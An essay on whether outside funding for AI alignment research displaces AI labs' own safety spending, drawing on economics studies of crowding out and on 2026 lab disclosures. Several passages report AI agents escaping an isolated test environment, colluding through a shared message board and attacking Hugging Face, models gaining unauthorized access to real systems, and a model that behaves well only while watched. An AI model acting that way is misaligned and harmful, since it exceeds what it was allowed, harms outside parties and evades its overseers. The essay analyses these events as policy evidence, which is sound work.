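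Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, built a model of how grants act as signals. In the model the government knows the quality of a charity and donors don't, so donors guess it from how much the government gives. The change in one person's gift when the government raises everyone's tax by a dollar, and gives the proceeds to the charity, is

(*u″* + *N* · *v_GG* + *v_Gα* · *α′*) / (−*u″* − *v_GG*)

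Here *N* is the number of people. The terms *u″* and *v_GG* are negative because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, whether people spend it on themselves or on the charity. The denominator is therefore positive, and the first two terms in the numerator reduce gifts, which is ordinary crowding out. The last term, the signal, multiplies how much more an extra dollar is worth at a better charity (*v_Gα*) by how much a bigger grant raises people's opinion of the charity (*α′*). If that term is large enough, gifts rise. For a donor who already knows the charity's quality, *α′* is zero, so only crowding out remains.

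Heutel then tested for crowding in using the tax returns of 29,207 American social service charities from 1998 to 2003. An extra dollar of grants raised private donations by about 15 to 30 cents. The effect was larger among newer charities, which donors know less about, as the signaling idea predicts. The evidence is weaker than he suggests by calling it "strong." Most of the estimates were significant only at the 10% level, the main one just missed even that, and a standard test suggested that his instruments predicted grants poorly.

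Heutel found crowding in and Andreoni and Payne found 75% crowding out in the same six kinds of charity, mostly because their figures measure different things. Heutel controls for fundraising, so his figure is the donors' response when fundraising doesn't change. The matching figure in Andreoni and Payne's American study is the 4 cent increase, not the 76 cent fall. Both studies suggest that American donors respond to grants by giving about the same amount or slightly more.

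Heutel also checked whether private donations displace government grants, which would happen if officials cut grants to charities that are doing well. In most versions, he estimated a displacement rate between 30% and 190%, but none of those estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. In AI, the equivalent would be a foundation leaving areas where labs have started to spend.

Other studies he cites found mixed results. One found that each dollar of public welfare spending displaced 20 to 38 cents of giving to Presbyterian churches. Another found that government funding attracted private money to research universities, which are a closer comparison for alignment research than food banks are.

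De Wit and Bekkers combined the results of many such studies in a 2017 meta-analysis. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out, and the rest showed crowding in. A dollar of government support reduced private gifts by about 64 cents in laboratory experiments but raised them by about 6 cents in studies of real donations.

The gap makes sense, because an experiment removes most of what complicates real giving. The subjects can see exactly how much the "government" has contributed, nobody needs to ask them for money, and they don't have to guess a charity's quality. But the 6 cents is probably too optimistic, because some of the older real-world studies have the bias Payne describes. A lab's research managers fall somewhere between the experimental subjects and real donors. They follow what outside groups publish much more closely than donors follow a charity's tax filings, but a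 university's paper rarely replaces their own work as neatly as one dollar replaces another in an experiment.

### Money paid to companies

A company that receives a government research grant may use it for a project it was going to do anyway and keep the money it would have spent. David, Hall and Toole surveyed studies of this effect in 2000 and found that about a third reported net displacement. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues still described the findings as conflicting. They noted that companies respond differently depending on their size and how much research they do.

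Company size seems to explain a lot. Lach (2002) studied Israeli manufacturers that received research subsidies. For each extra shekel of subsidy, small companies eventually spent about 11 more of their own. The effect for large companies was negative but not statistically significant. Because large companies received most of the subsidies, the average effect was only about a quarter of a shekel, which was also not statistically significant.

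Small companies often have good projects that they can't pay for, and a grant can get one started. Howell's 2017 study of US Department of Energy grants supports this. The department ranks its applicants, so she could compare companies just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, which should otherwise be nearly identical. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and it helped most where companies were short of cash.

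But small companies don't always spend more of their own money on research when they receive grants. Wallsten (2000) studied a US program that sets aside research money for small businesses and found that the grants replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. One likely reason is that officials want to fund projects that succeed, and the projects most likely to succeed are also the ones a company would have paid for itself. Grantmakers in alignment are also tempted to choose the projects most likely to succeed.

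The evidence most favorable to outside funding comes from defense. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in military research budgets as an instrument for government research funding, because those budgets depend more on wars and politics than on which technologies companies find promising. Across industries in rich countries and among French companies, they found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by around 5%. But a defense ministry is also a customer, so a company that spends more of its own money on a fighter jet's radar may be hoping to sell the radar. No foundation can offer a lab a comparable contract for alignment.

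These results are less relevant to labs than they seem, because outside funders of alignment research mostly pay universities, nonprofits and public institutes. When a funder does pay a lab directly, the large companies in Lach's study would be the better comparison, because a lab that can raise billions of dollars doesn't need a grant to start a project it believes in.

### Research done outside the company

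A closer comparison is university research that a government funds and companies can then use. A 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues, as reported by Arora and colleagues, found that an extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health for a research area led drug and biotechnology companies to take out 2.3 more patents. More than half of the patents that came from the agency's grants were for diseases other than the one it had funded. A 2022 study of US energy research by Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent the grant recipients produced, others produced three more.

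But patents measure the output of companies' research, not their spending on it. A company that gets a good idea for free might patent more while spending less, so neither study gives a crowd-out rate.

Arora and colleagues measured what companies put in as well as what they got out. They separate three things that universities produce: published knowledge, trained people and inventions. In their model, each invention a company makes for itself costs

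*w*(*k*) × *φ*(*r*, *u*)

where *w* is the wage of inventors, which falls as universities train more people (*k*). The other term, *φ*, is the amount of work an invention takes, which falls with the company's own research (*r*) and with published knowledge (*u*). The model predicts different responses to each:

- More trained people make research and invention cheaper, so the company does more of both.
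- More university inventions mean the company can buy or license what it would have invented. It then invents less, and the research behind its own inventions is worth less too.
- More published knowledge can work in either direction. It may replace the company's own research, but it also makes inventing cheaper, and a company that invents more has more use for research.

To test this, Arora and colleagues followed 3,372 publicly traded US companies from 1986 to 2015. They needed to identify the university work relevant to each company, whether or not the company used it. For trained people, they matched doctoral dissertations to each company's patents with a language model that compares texts by meaning. For example, the model matched an MIT dissertation on wiring inside computer chips to patents held by Lattice, a chip company that did hire the dissertation's author in 2001. For published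 research and university patents, they matched by scientific field and type of technology.

Their instrument again comes from Congress. The subcommittees that set the budgets of federal research agencies tend to approve more money when their members are evenly split between the parties and when more of them are Democrats. Neither should have much to do with which technologies are promising that year. Arora and colleagues used the makeup of the subcommittees to predict each agency's research budget, then estimated how much of the money reached the fields each company worked in.

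In the simple comparison, companies with more university patents relevant to their work had slightly more patents of their own, but with the instrument, they had fewer. The table shows the estimated effect of a one standard deviation increase in each kind of university output.

| More of | Company's patents | Company's scientific papers | Prominent scientists employed | R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
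| Relevant PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38% |
| Relevant published research | no clear effect | no clear effect | slight increase at most | no clear effect |

The last column comes closest to what a lab's critics would mean by crowding out, but it is also the least certain. The 38% fall in R&D spending is only marginally significant, while there is stronger evidence for the 33% rise from PhD graduates.

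The percentages are also exaggerated. A one-standard-deviation increase nearly triples the average company's 266 relevant university patents. Arora and colleagues estimate its effect by scaling up the effect of a small change at the average in a straight line, but the equation they fitted flattens out. Under that equation, a one-standard-deviation increase in university patents cuts R&D spending by about 19%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in PhD graduates raises it by about 22%. For smaller changes, 10% more relevant university patents reduce a company's R&D spending by about 2%, and 10% more relevant PhD graduates raise it by slightly more than 2%.

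Arora and colleagues compare R&D dollars with numbers of patents and dissertations, so these are not crowd-out rates either. But they show that the effect of public money can be positive or negative depending on what it buys. Over the whole period, the two effects largely offset each other. Arora and colleagues estimate that, on balance, the growth of university science reduced the number of company patents by about 1.5% a year.

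University patents could lead a company to do less research, either because it licenses them instead or because startups use them to compete with it. Arora and colleagues used stock prices to compare the two effects. Cheap inventions to license should make a company more valuable, and new competitors should make it less valuable. They found that companies were worth less relative to their assets when there were more university patents relevant to their work, so competition was probably the stronger effect. A university that releases a free safety test isn't selling a rival chatbot, so the part of the displacement that comes from competition probably wouldn't happen in alignment.

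Companies at the frontier of technology reacted differently. Arora and colleagues define these as the 10% of companies with the most patents that combine technologies in new ways. Extra university patents had almost no effect on how many patents these companies took out, and reduced their scientific papers by less than half as much as at other companies. Frontier companies also gained more from PhD graduates. The patent result is partly circular, because a company counts as frontier in a year when it has many novel patents. The results for papers and scientists have less of this problem. The comparison doesn't cover R&D spending, which a funder would most want to know about.

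The effect of university patents also varied by industry. In the life sciences, they didn't reduce the number of papers companies published, perhaps because drug companies often work with university startups or buy them. This fits what Azoulay and colleagues found, but Arora and colleagues warn against assuming that other industries work like medicine. In computing and software, university patents reduced company patents about as much as in most of the sample.

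In April 2026, Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2026) announced that *Management Science* had accepted a revised version of this study, titled *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*. Its main results are still that PhD graduates raise company innovation, and that university patents replace company patents and reduce the need for in-house research. The wording on published research is more cautious than in 2023. The revised version reports little direct response "on average", with stronger complementarity in the life sciences and among companies near the frontier.

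*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that large American companies near the technological frontier were likely to invest in research, particularly in fields where American universities were behind. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that companies do the research they need and can't get elsewhere. AI labs may be in that position now, since few universities can train a frontier model or study one from the inside.

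### What carries over to AI labs

The charity studies found a lot of displacement, but most of it came from charities doing less fundraising. The equivalent in AI would be a nonprofit that wins a large foundation grant and stops applying to labs for money, which could happen with OpenAI's grant program for outside safety researchers. That wouldn't shrink a lab's own research team, where most of its safety spending probably goes. So the 75% figure shouldn't be used even as a rough estimate for labs.

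The finding about well-informed donors is more worrying and seems more likely to apply to AI labs. Canadian foundations gave less to charities that had won government grants, and their reasoning isn't specific to charity. A lab that sees a government institute running good tests can also decide that its money would do more elsewhere.

The evidence on trained people is the most encouraging for funders. It was statistically stronger than the evidence on R&D displacement and held across industries, and the effect was larger at the frontier. If it applies to labs, fellowships and doctoral grants in alignment should lead them to do more research, as long as the money adds researchers rather than just raising their pay. But a lab could hire someone with a doctorate in alignment to work on capabilities. Arora and colleagues measured whether companies did more research overall, not whether graduates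 stayed in the field they were funded to study.

A similar problem affects every study of company research in this section. Suppose a lab spends 1,000 on R&D, of which 60 goes to safety, and outside funding leads it to move 30 of the 60 into capability research. Its safety spending has halved, but a study of total R&D would find no crowding out, because the total is still 1,000. Or if public money leads a lab to raise its R&D spending by 5%, as in the defense studies, all of the increase might go to making models more powerful. Because safety is such a small part of what labs do, we can learn very little about it from evidence on their research as a whole.

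Labs are also far bigger than the companies in these studies. In the 2023 sample, the median company spent $12 million a year on R&D, and a company at the 90th percentile spent $203 million. Anthropic spends far more than that on computing, even excluding the part that goes to serving customers. Lach's results suggest that large companies are less likely to spend more of their own money when they receive public money, but his largest companies were far smaller than a frontier lab.

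Fast growth might make displacement easier. An established company usually has to cancel a project or lay people off to cut its research, which is unpleasant and sometimes public. A lab that is doubling in size can hire fewer safety researchers than it had planned, without laying anyone off. Arora and colleagues looked for effects a year after the university work appeared, and most of the companies they studied were growing at a more ordinary pace. A lab whose plans change every few months could respond to outside funding sooner, or a change in strategy could make its response hard to detect.

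There are also only five or so labs, so unusual behavior by one may not cancel out the way it can in an average over thousands of companies. If one chief executive cares a lot about alignment and another doesn't, their labs could respond to the same grant in opposite ways, and the average from other industries would describe neither of them.

Rivalry probably affects AI labs' research spending as it does other companies'. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) used 800,000 scientific papers by company researchers, and the patents that cited them, to track who used each company's research. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. Labs therefore probably spend more on research that improves their own products than on methods any rival could copy, so outside money for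 those methods has less lab spending to displace.

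## What sets the size of a lab's alignment budget?

A lab might pay for alignment research because safer products earn more, because it fears accidents and regulation, because its founders and staff believe in the work, or because it has computing power to spare. Outside research would affect each of these motives differently. Labs don't appear to publish how they set their alignment budgets, so the evidence has to come from economic models, company statements and how labs have responded when something went wrong.

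### Profit from safer products

Labs sell access to their models to other companies, which lose money and customers when the models misbehave. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* argues that business buyers now have to weigh the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership before committing to the company for years. That is a trade journalist's judgment, but the mechanism is plausible, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works it out mathematically.

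Tsoy's model has one provider, which we can think of as a lab, and several competing firms that build its AI model into their products. For example, the firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The lab and the firms act in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its model.
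2. Each firm bargains with the lab over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce.

A firm's cost of producing one unit, including the cost of accidents, is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the lab trains on and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The cost would be *a* if safety training were perfect, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *β* measures how quickly more data prevents them. The number *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because the lab's general data fits a travel agency's problems less well than the agency's own data does. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the lab are as useful as 100 from the firm.

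Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety, whoever supplies it. If that total is 100, the firm adds 60 when the lab's training provides 40, and 30 when it provides 70. Each unit of safety the lab adds therefore replaces one unit of the firm's own, until the firm adds none.

Tsoy assumes that the lab loses nothing when an accident happens. The lab still pays for safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms, and bargaining gives the lab part of that value through a higher fee. With a flat subscription, the fee is the cost of running the model plus a fraction of what the firm gains from using it. Suppose the fraction is 40% and a training project would save each of ten firms $1 million. The lab would collect $4 million of the $10 million in savings, so it would turn down the project if it cost $5 million. The firms would be willing to contribute as a group, but each one bargains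 separately, after the lab has decided.

Competition between the firms has mixed effects. A firm with a safer product has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competing firms want more safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit. With five firms selling moderately similar products (*β* = 1 and a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the difference is about 53% by Tsoy's formulas. But adding competitors also leaves each firm with less profit to protect, which can reduce the total amount of safety. The lab's own investment rises with the number of firms, because one round of training helps them all.

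Tsoy also works out what regulators could do:

| Policy | Safety investment | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | No change if firms already meet it. Otherwise it rises, and the lab never invests less. | Can rise under a moderate rule. Falls under a strict one, and firms may stop using the model. |
| Audits that hold the lab to a minimum | The lab may invest more, but firms cut their own work in response. | Can rise under a moderate rule. Falls under a strict one, and the lab may leave the market. |
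| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Falls |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the subsidy goes to the right party | Rises, at public expense |

The "right party" in the last row depends on whether the firms still do some safety training themselves. If they do, a modest subsidy to the lab leads the lab to do more and the firms to do less, so the total stays the same. In that case, only a subsidy to the firms raises the total. Once the firms have stopped, a subsidy to the lab also raises the total.

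The model has no outside funder, but we can add one. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of training, the lab supplies 40, and outside researchers give away training data worth 30. The firms cut their own work from 60 to 30. The lab changes nothing, because each extra unit of its training still saves the firms the same amount of money. The lab starts to cut only when outsiders supply more than 60, because the firms then have nothing left to cut. So if profit sets the budget, outside work displaces spending by the lab's customers before it displaces the lab's own.

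Outside research that makes safety training cheaper can crowd in a lab's spending or reduce it, depending on whose costs it cuts. With *ρ* at 0.5, a method that halves only the lab's cost per example leads it to use four times as many examples and spend twice as much, as long as the firms still do some of their own training. But if the method is public and halves the firms' costs as well, the lab's training saves them less money, so the lab does the same amount of training as before for half the money.

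All of this comes from a model that nobody has tested against labs' accounts. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply to a chatbot's bad advice but not to an AI system that deceives its developers. Labs could have a much weaker profit motive for preventing deception, since customers may never notice it.

### Fear of incidents and regulation

An accident could cost a lab far more than a few annoyed customers would, but labs may still spend too little on preventing one. Trout (2025) explains why in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Safety research has large upfront costs and helps rivals who paid nothing, and competition for market share leads labs to spend on other work instead. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care about damages beyond that point. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks compulsory insurance against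 catastrophes would help.

Labs also share a reputation, so an accident at one could hurt the others. Trout compares this danger to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant that damaged the whole industry. Each lab benefits when its rivals are careful, which makes preventing accidents partly a public good. The models of giving discussed earlier would therefore predict that outside funding displaces some of the labs' own spending.

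In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If fear sets labs' safety spending, a shock like this should raise it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

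OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a total. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) guessed that the compute for investigating the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is roughly the size of the whole grant program for outside safety researchers that OpenAI announced in 2023.

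It's hard to say how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI also cited early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level, which meant stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI would probably have had to spend much of this money even if its agents had never touched Hugging Face.

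The timing at Anthropic also suggests that the break-in did not prompt its staff reassignments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The effort began in early April, three months before the break-in, and most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic attributes the effort to its exposure growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model had become a target for well-funded attackers. The move was temporary, and 150 people is less than 3% of the workforce Anthropic had by September.

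Anthropic's changes after July were narrower. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model trains on. It also built systems that block a model's escape attempt before the action runs. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company stopped developing more powerful models.

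These events are decent evidence that a lab can move staff and compute quickly when it feels threatened, but much weaker evidence about alignment research. Most of the measures were security and monitoring, and neither company published a before-and-after figure for its alignment budget. OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, which is too vague to show whether its spending changed.

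If fear sets a lab's alignment budget, the lab can cut back when outsiders publish a method that makes escapes less likely. An outside test that exposes dangerous behavior gives it a reason to spend more. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute recorded 19 such actions across Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic cites the institute's report alongside three cases of its own when it explains its new measures. This may be the closest thing to visible crowding in at a lab, but Anthropic had disclosed its own cases five days earlier, and those might have been enough to prompt the measures.

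Regulation can also either prevent or allow displacement. A law requiring labs to spend a fixed share of their compute on safety would keep outside research from displacing that spending, because a lab would owe the same share regardless. If the law required only a safe result, a lab could meet the standard with outside work and spend less itself.

### The convictions of founders and staff

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to build a large alignment budget on conviction. In July 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to do the work.

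The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to Longterm Wiki. Leike said publicly as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Press reports that month, citing unnamed sources, said the team never received the promised 20%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute this.

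The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, keeping the promise in full would have given the team only 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

An alignment budget that depends on a few leaders' beliefs can disappear when they leave, unless they control the company. Anthropic's founders will be harder to remove. According to thezvi, they jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so the founders could pay for far more alignment research. But thezvi reads the company's filing as ruling out any slowdown unless rivals slow down too, which suggests that competition limits how far the founders will act on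 their beliefs.

How a lab responds to outside research then depends on what its founders believe. If they care only about how much alignment research the world has, they will cut back when others pay, like the givers in Warr's theorem, but they won't if they believe their own lab has a duty to contribute. A lab that pledged a fixed amount of compute, as OpenAI did, wouldn't change that amount in response to outside grants if it kept its pledge.

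Outside funding is more likely to displace spending based on public goals than spending set by a fixed pledge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which need large efforts across the company. If Anthropic sets its budget to meet these goals, it would spend less as outsiders did more, like the lab with a fixed safety target described earlier.

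### The compute that training and customers leave over

Alignment might get only the compute that nobody else in the company needs. At Anthropic that wouldn't be much, because, as Gan notes, the company has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool that it can move between research, model development, customers and internal use. By thezvi's count, it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, but much of that will arrive over many years, so for now more compute for safety means less for something else.

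Gan studies which use of compute a lab should cut to make room for safety. In the model, a regulator divides one lab's compute to minimize the chance that humans lose control of AI. The regulator can't reduce customers' services by more than a set amount or delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Total compute doubles every six months, and it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan presents as a judgment, not an estimate.

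At the start, half of safety learning comes from studying models the lab has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Capability research also has diminishing returns, so halving its share delays the endpoint by about four months.

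Suppose customers give up all the extra compute and lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months. Safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If the lab does more of the safety work early, when compute is scarcer and customers lose less, the chance falls to about 51%.

Taking a unit of safety compute from capability research rather than from customers reduces risk about 25% more, because slower progress gives safety research more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research ends. Which source is better depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. If their share of compute after the 18 months would be above 63.5%, it's better to take safety compute from them now, and if it would be lower, it's better to slow capability research.

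The answer also changes if the lab starts with more than about 64% of its compute in capability research, because the lab then loses less by slowing that research, whatever customers could use later. Real labs are on both sides of that threshold. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra services lose value for customers, and ranges from about 37% to 240% across the four assumptions Gan compares in most detail.

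The lab in Gan's paper has no aims of its own, so the paper shows what a regulator should do but can't be used to predict how a lab will behave. OpenAI's pause in August took compute away from capability training, but OpenAI didn't say how much of that compute went to alignment research and how much sat idle.

Gan doesn't include outside research, but adding it wouldn't change the regulator's choice when customers provide all the extra compute. The regulator would use the whole allowance of lost services however much outsiders contributed, so safety would still get 14.8% and the crowd-out rate would be zero. A lab that gave safety a fixed leftover would behave the same way. But this result depends on the regulator having no other use for the allowance, whereas a lab that is short of compute has other uses for it.

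Outside research also resembles the safety learning that needs no dedicated compute from the lab. When Gan raises the share of such learning from half to nine tenths, slowing capability research becomes the more efficient way to reduce risk in every case, because more safety knowledge accumulates in the extra time. A lab in a race could easily do the opposite by relying on outside research, cutting its own safety compute and putting the savings into capability research. Outside researchers would then have less time to finish their work before more dangerous models arrived.

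## How could outside money let labs spend less?

Outside money could reduce what a lab spends on safety by funding research the lab would have done itself, paying others to test its models, or giving it cash that lets it move its own money elsewhere. It might also make safety cheaper, and the lab might use the gain to build more powerful models sooner. The evidence comes from theoretical models and from what labs and their testers have disclosed, not from measurements of lab spending.

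### Work that labs would have done anyway

Some people in AI safety argue that donors often pay for work that labs would soon have done anyway. Given the commercial reasons for safety described earlier, a lab will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than it would in capability research. If outsiders do some of the commercially useful safety work, the lab reaches that point after spending less.

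Suppose a lab earns $2 for every dollar it puts into capabilities, however much it spends. Its first dollars of safety work earn more than that, but the return falls to $2 once $60 million of useful safety work exists. On its own, the lab spends $60 million on safety. If outsiders fund $20 million of the same work, the lab spends $40 million and puts the $20 million it saves into capabilities, so the crowd-out rate is 100%. If the return on capabilities also fell as the lab spent more on them, the rate would be lower, like the 94% in the earlier budget model.

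On this view, the funder may even do slight harm, because the lab spends its savings on moving faster. Publishing a method increases the harm, because every lab that uses the method saves money. The same reasoning applies to someone who takes a safety job that the lab would have filled anyway. But a person who worries about catastrophic risk may do the job better than the lab's alternative hire, because they may be less willing to accept a fix that only makes a model look safe.

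Outside money doesn't replace lab spending on research that matters for preventing a catastrophe but does little for sales, because the lab wasn't going to pay for it. There may be less of this research than there used to be. Until recently, labs had little commercial reason to fund work on AI systems that evade human control, but the July break-in at Hugging Face gave them one. If a lab could easily publish a project itself in a few months, paying a university to do it now adds very little.

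It isn't clear that labs balance safety against capabilities as precisely as this. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and a company can't precisely compare returns it can't measure. OpenAI's rush to add monitoring after July suggests that it had been spending less on safety than even its own commercial interests required. When a lab underspends by mistake, outsiders do work that nobody else was about to do.

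But displacement can happen without much calculation. A research manager who reads that a university has a good method for catching sabotage in AI-written code can assign the engineer who was going to work on that problem to something more urgent.

The argument also assumes that outside work is a close substitute for the lab's own. If each outside dollar replaces only 50 cents' worth of the lab's work, the lab in the example cuts $10 million instead of $20 million. The table below sorts kinds of alignment and safety research by how likely labs are to pay for them without outside funding. The ratings are inferences from what labs sell and which teams they have set up.

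| Kind of work | Lab's own reason to pay | Would labs fund it unaided? | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | Customers notice failures | Yes | High, if the outside method is ready to use |
| Standard tests for dangerous abilities | Labs need the results to decide on releases | Mostly | High |
| Monitoring and containing AI agents | Escapes are expensive and embarrassing | Yes, especially since July 2026 | Moderate, because only the lab can run the system |
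| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Some help in finding faults | Partly | Moderate |
| Demonstrations that a model deceives people | Mixed, since they can be bad publicity | Sometimes | Low |
| Aligning systems much smarter than people | Weak until such systems exist | Unreliably, as OpenAI's Superalignment team showed | Low |
| Theory far from any product | Almost none | Rarely | Close to zero |
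| Independent checks on a lab's claims | Credibility | A lab can't do this itself | Low |

The first rows probably cover a growing part of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe, which academics might once have done. This makes overlap with outside projects more likely. It also weakens the claim that donors have kept labs from building safety teams, although a growing team could still be smaller than it would have been without outside money.

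The best reply to the whole argument is that outside money can buy independent research, which people may trust more than a lab's own. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. A lab could have run the same experiment, but it would have had a reason to pick tasks that suited its own models, and its rivals might not have trusted the result. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research and helps keep its work accurate. METR has an interest in saying this on a fundraising page, but the point about trust seems right. Even so, a lab might skip an internal test because METR has run a similar one, and the lab's managers may care much less than the public about who ran it.

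### Fewer failures, less pressure

Outside money could also reduce labs' spending when it pays for work they would not have done themselves. Visible failures worry the public, governments and the labs, which leads to more safety work. That work prevents failures, so people worry less and the effort drops again. Outside research that prevents failures would therefore weaken the pressure on labs to spend more later.

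People who make this argument compare labs' spending to a boiler controlled by a thermostat. If you add an electric heater to the room, the boiler runs less and the temperature ends up the same. Outside funding would likewise fully displace labs' own spending if pressure on labs kept rising until failures fell to a number the public could tolerate.

Outside funding displaces less lab spending if people worry in proportion to the failures they see. Suppose there would be 100 visible failures a year without any safety work, and each unit of work prevents one of them. If labs do half a unit of work for each failure that remains, they end up doing about 33 units, and 67 failures remain. If outsiders then do 30 units, the labs cut back to about 23, and failures fall to about 47. The labs' cut offsets a third of the outside work. If labs did two units of work for each remaining failure, their cut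 would offset two thirds. The size of the effect depends on how strongly labs and governments react to failures, which nobody knows.

The safeguards that labs added after the July break-in give some support to the first half of this loop, though Anthropic had begun strengthening its security months earlier. There is no equally clear case of a lab cutting its safety work because nothing had gone wrong for a while. Government pressure also comes late and unevenly. One accident could lead to a strict law that stays in force through years without another.

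The argument also applies only to outside work that makes failures rarer or harder to see. Work that exposes failures, like the UK AI Security Institute's tests described earlier, has the opposite effect. Basic theory takes many years to have either effect.

Even where the loop exists, people could be satisfied with too little safety. They react to the failures they see, and a model that behaves well only while watched would produce few of those. Research on such a model wouldn't reduce the pressure on labs, because there would be hardly any to reduce. The loop would also stop working once AI systems could do irreparable damage, since nobody would be in a position to spend more on safety after such a failure.

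### Free testing and investigation

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, and neither it nor its US counterpart appears to charge labs for testing their models. METR relies on donations. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the companies gave it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that AI companies normally bill for. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several labs also give it free access for research outside evaluations. So the labs contribute in kind, and donors or taxpayers pay the salaries.

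If these testers did not exist, a lab would have to hire more testers, pay a commercial firm or skip the tests. Free testing saves the lab money only in the first two cases. A lab that has promised in its safety rules to check each new model for hacking ability would probably pay for that check anyway, so a free outside check could well displace some of the lab's spending. Labs still run many tests themselves, but that doesn't show how many they would run without outside help.

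A lab can also learn from tests of its rivals' models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entering a market to free-ride on what their rivals learn from experimenting. When a government institute publishes how one company's agents got around its safeguards, other companies learn something about their own agents without paying for it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents cooperated through a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in keeping with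 its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

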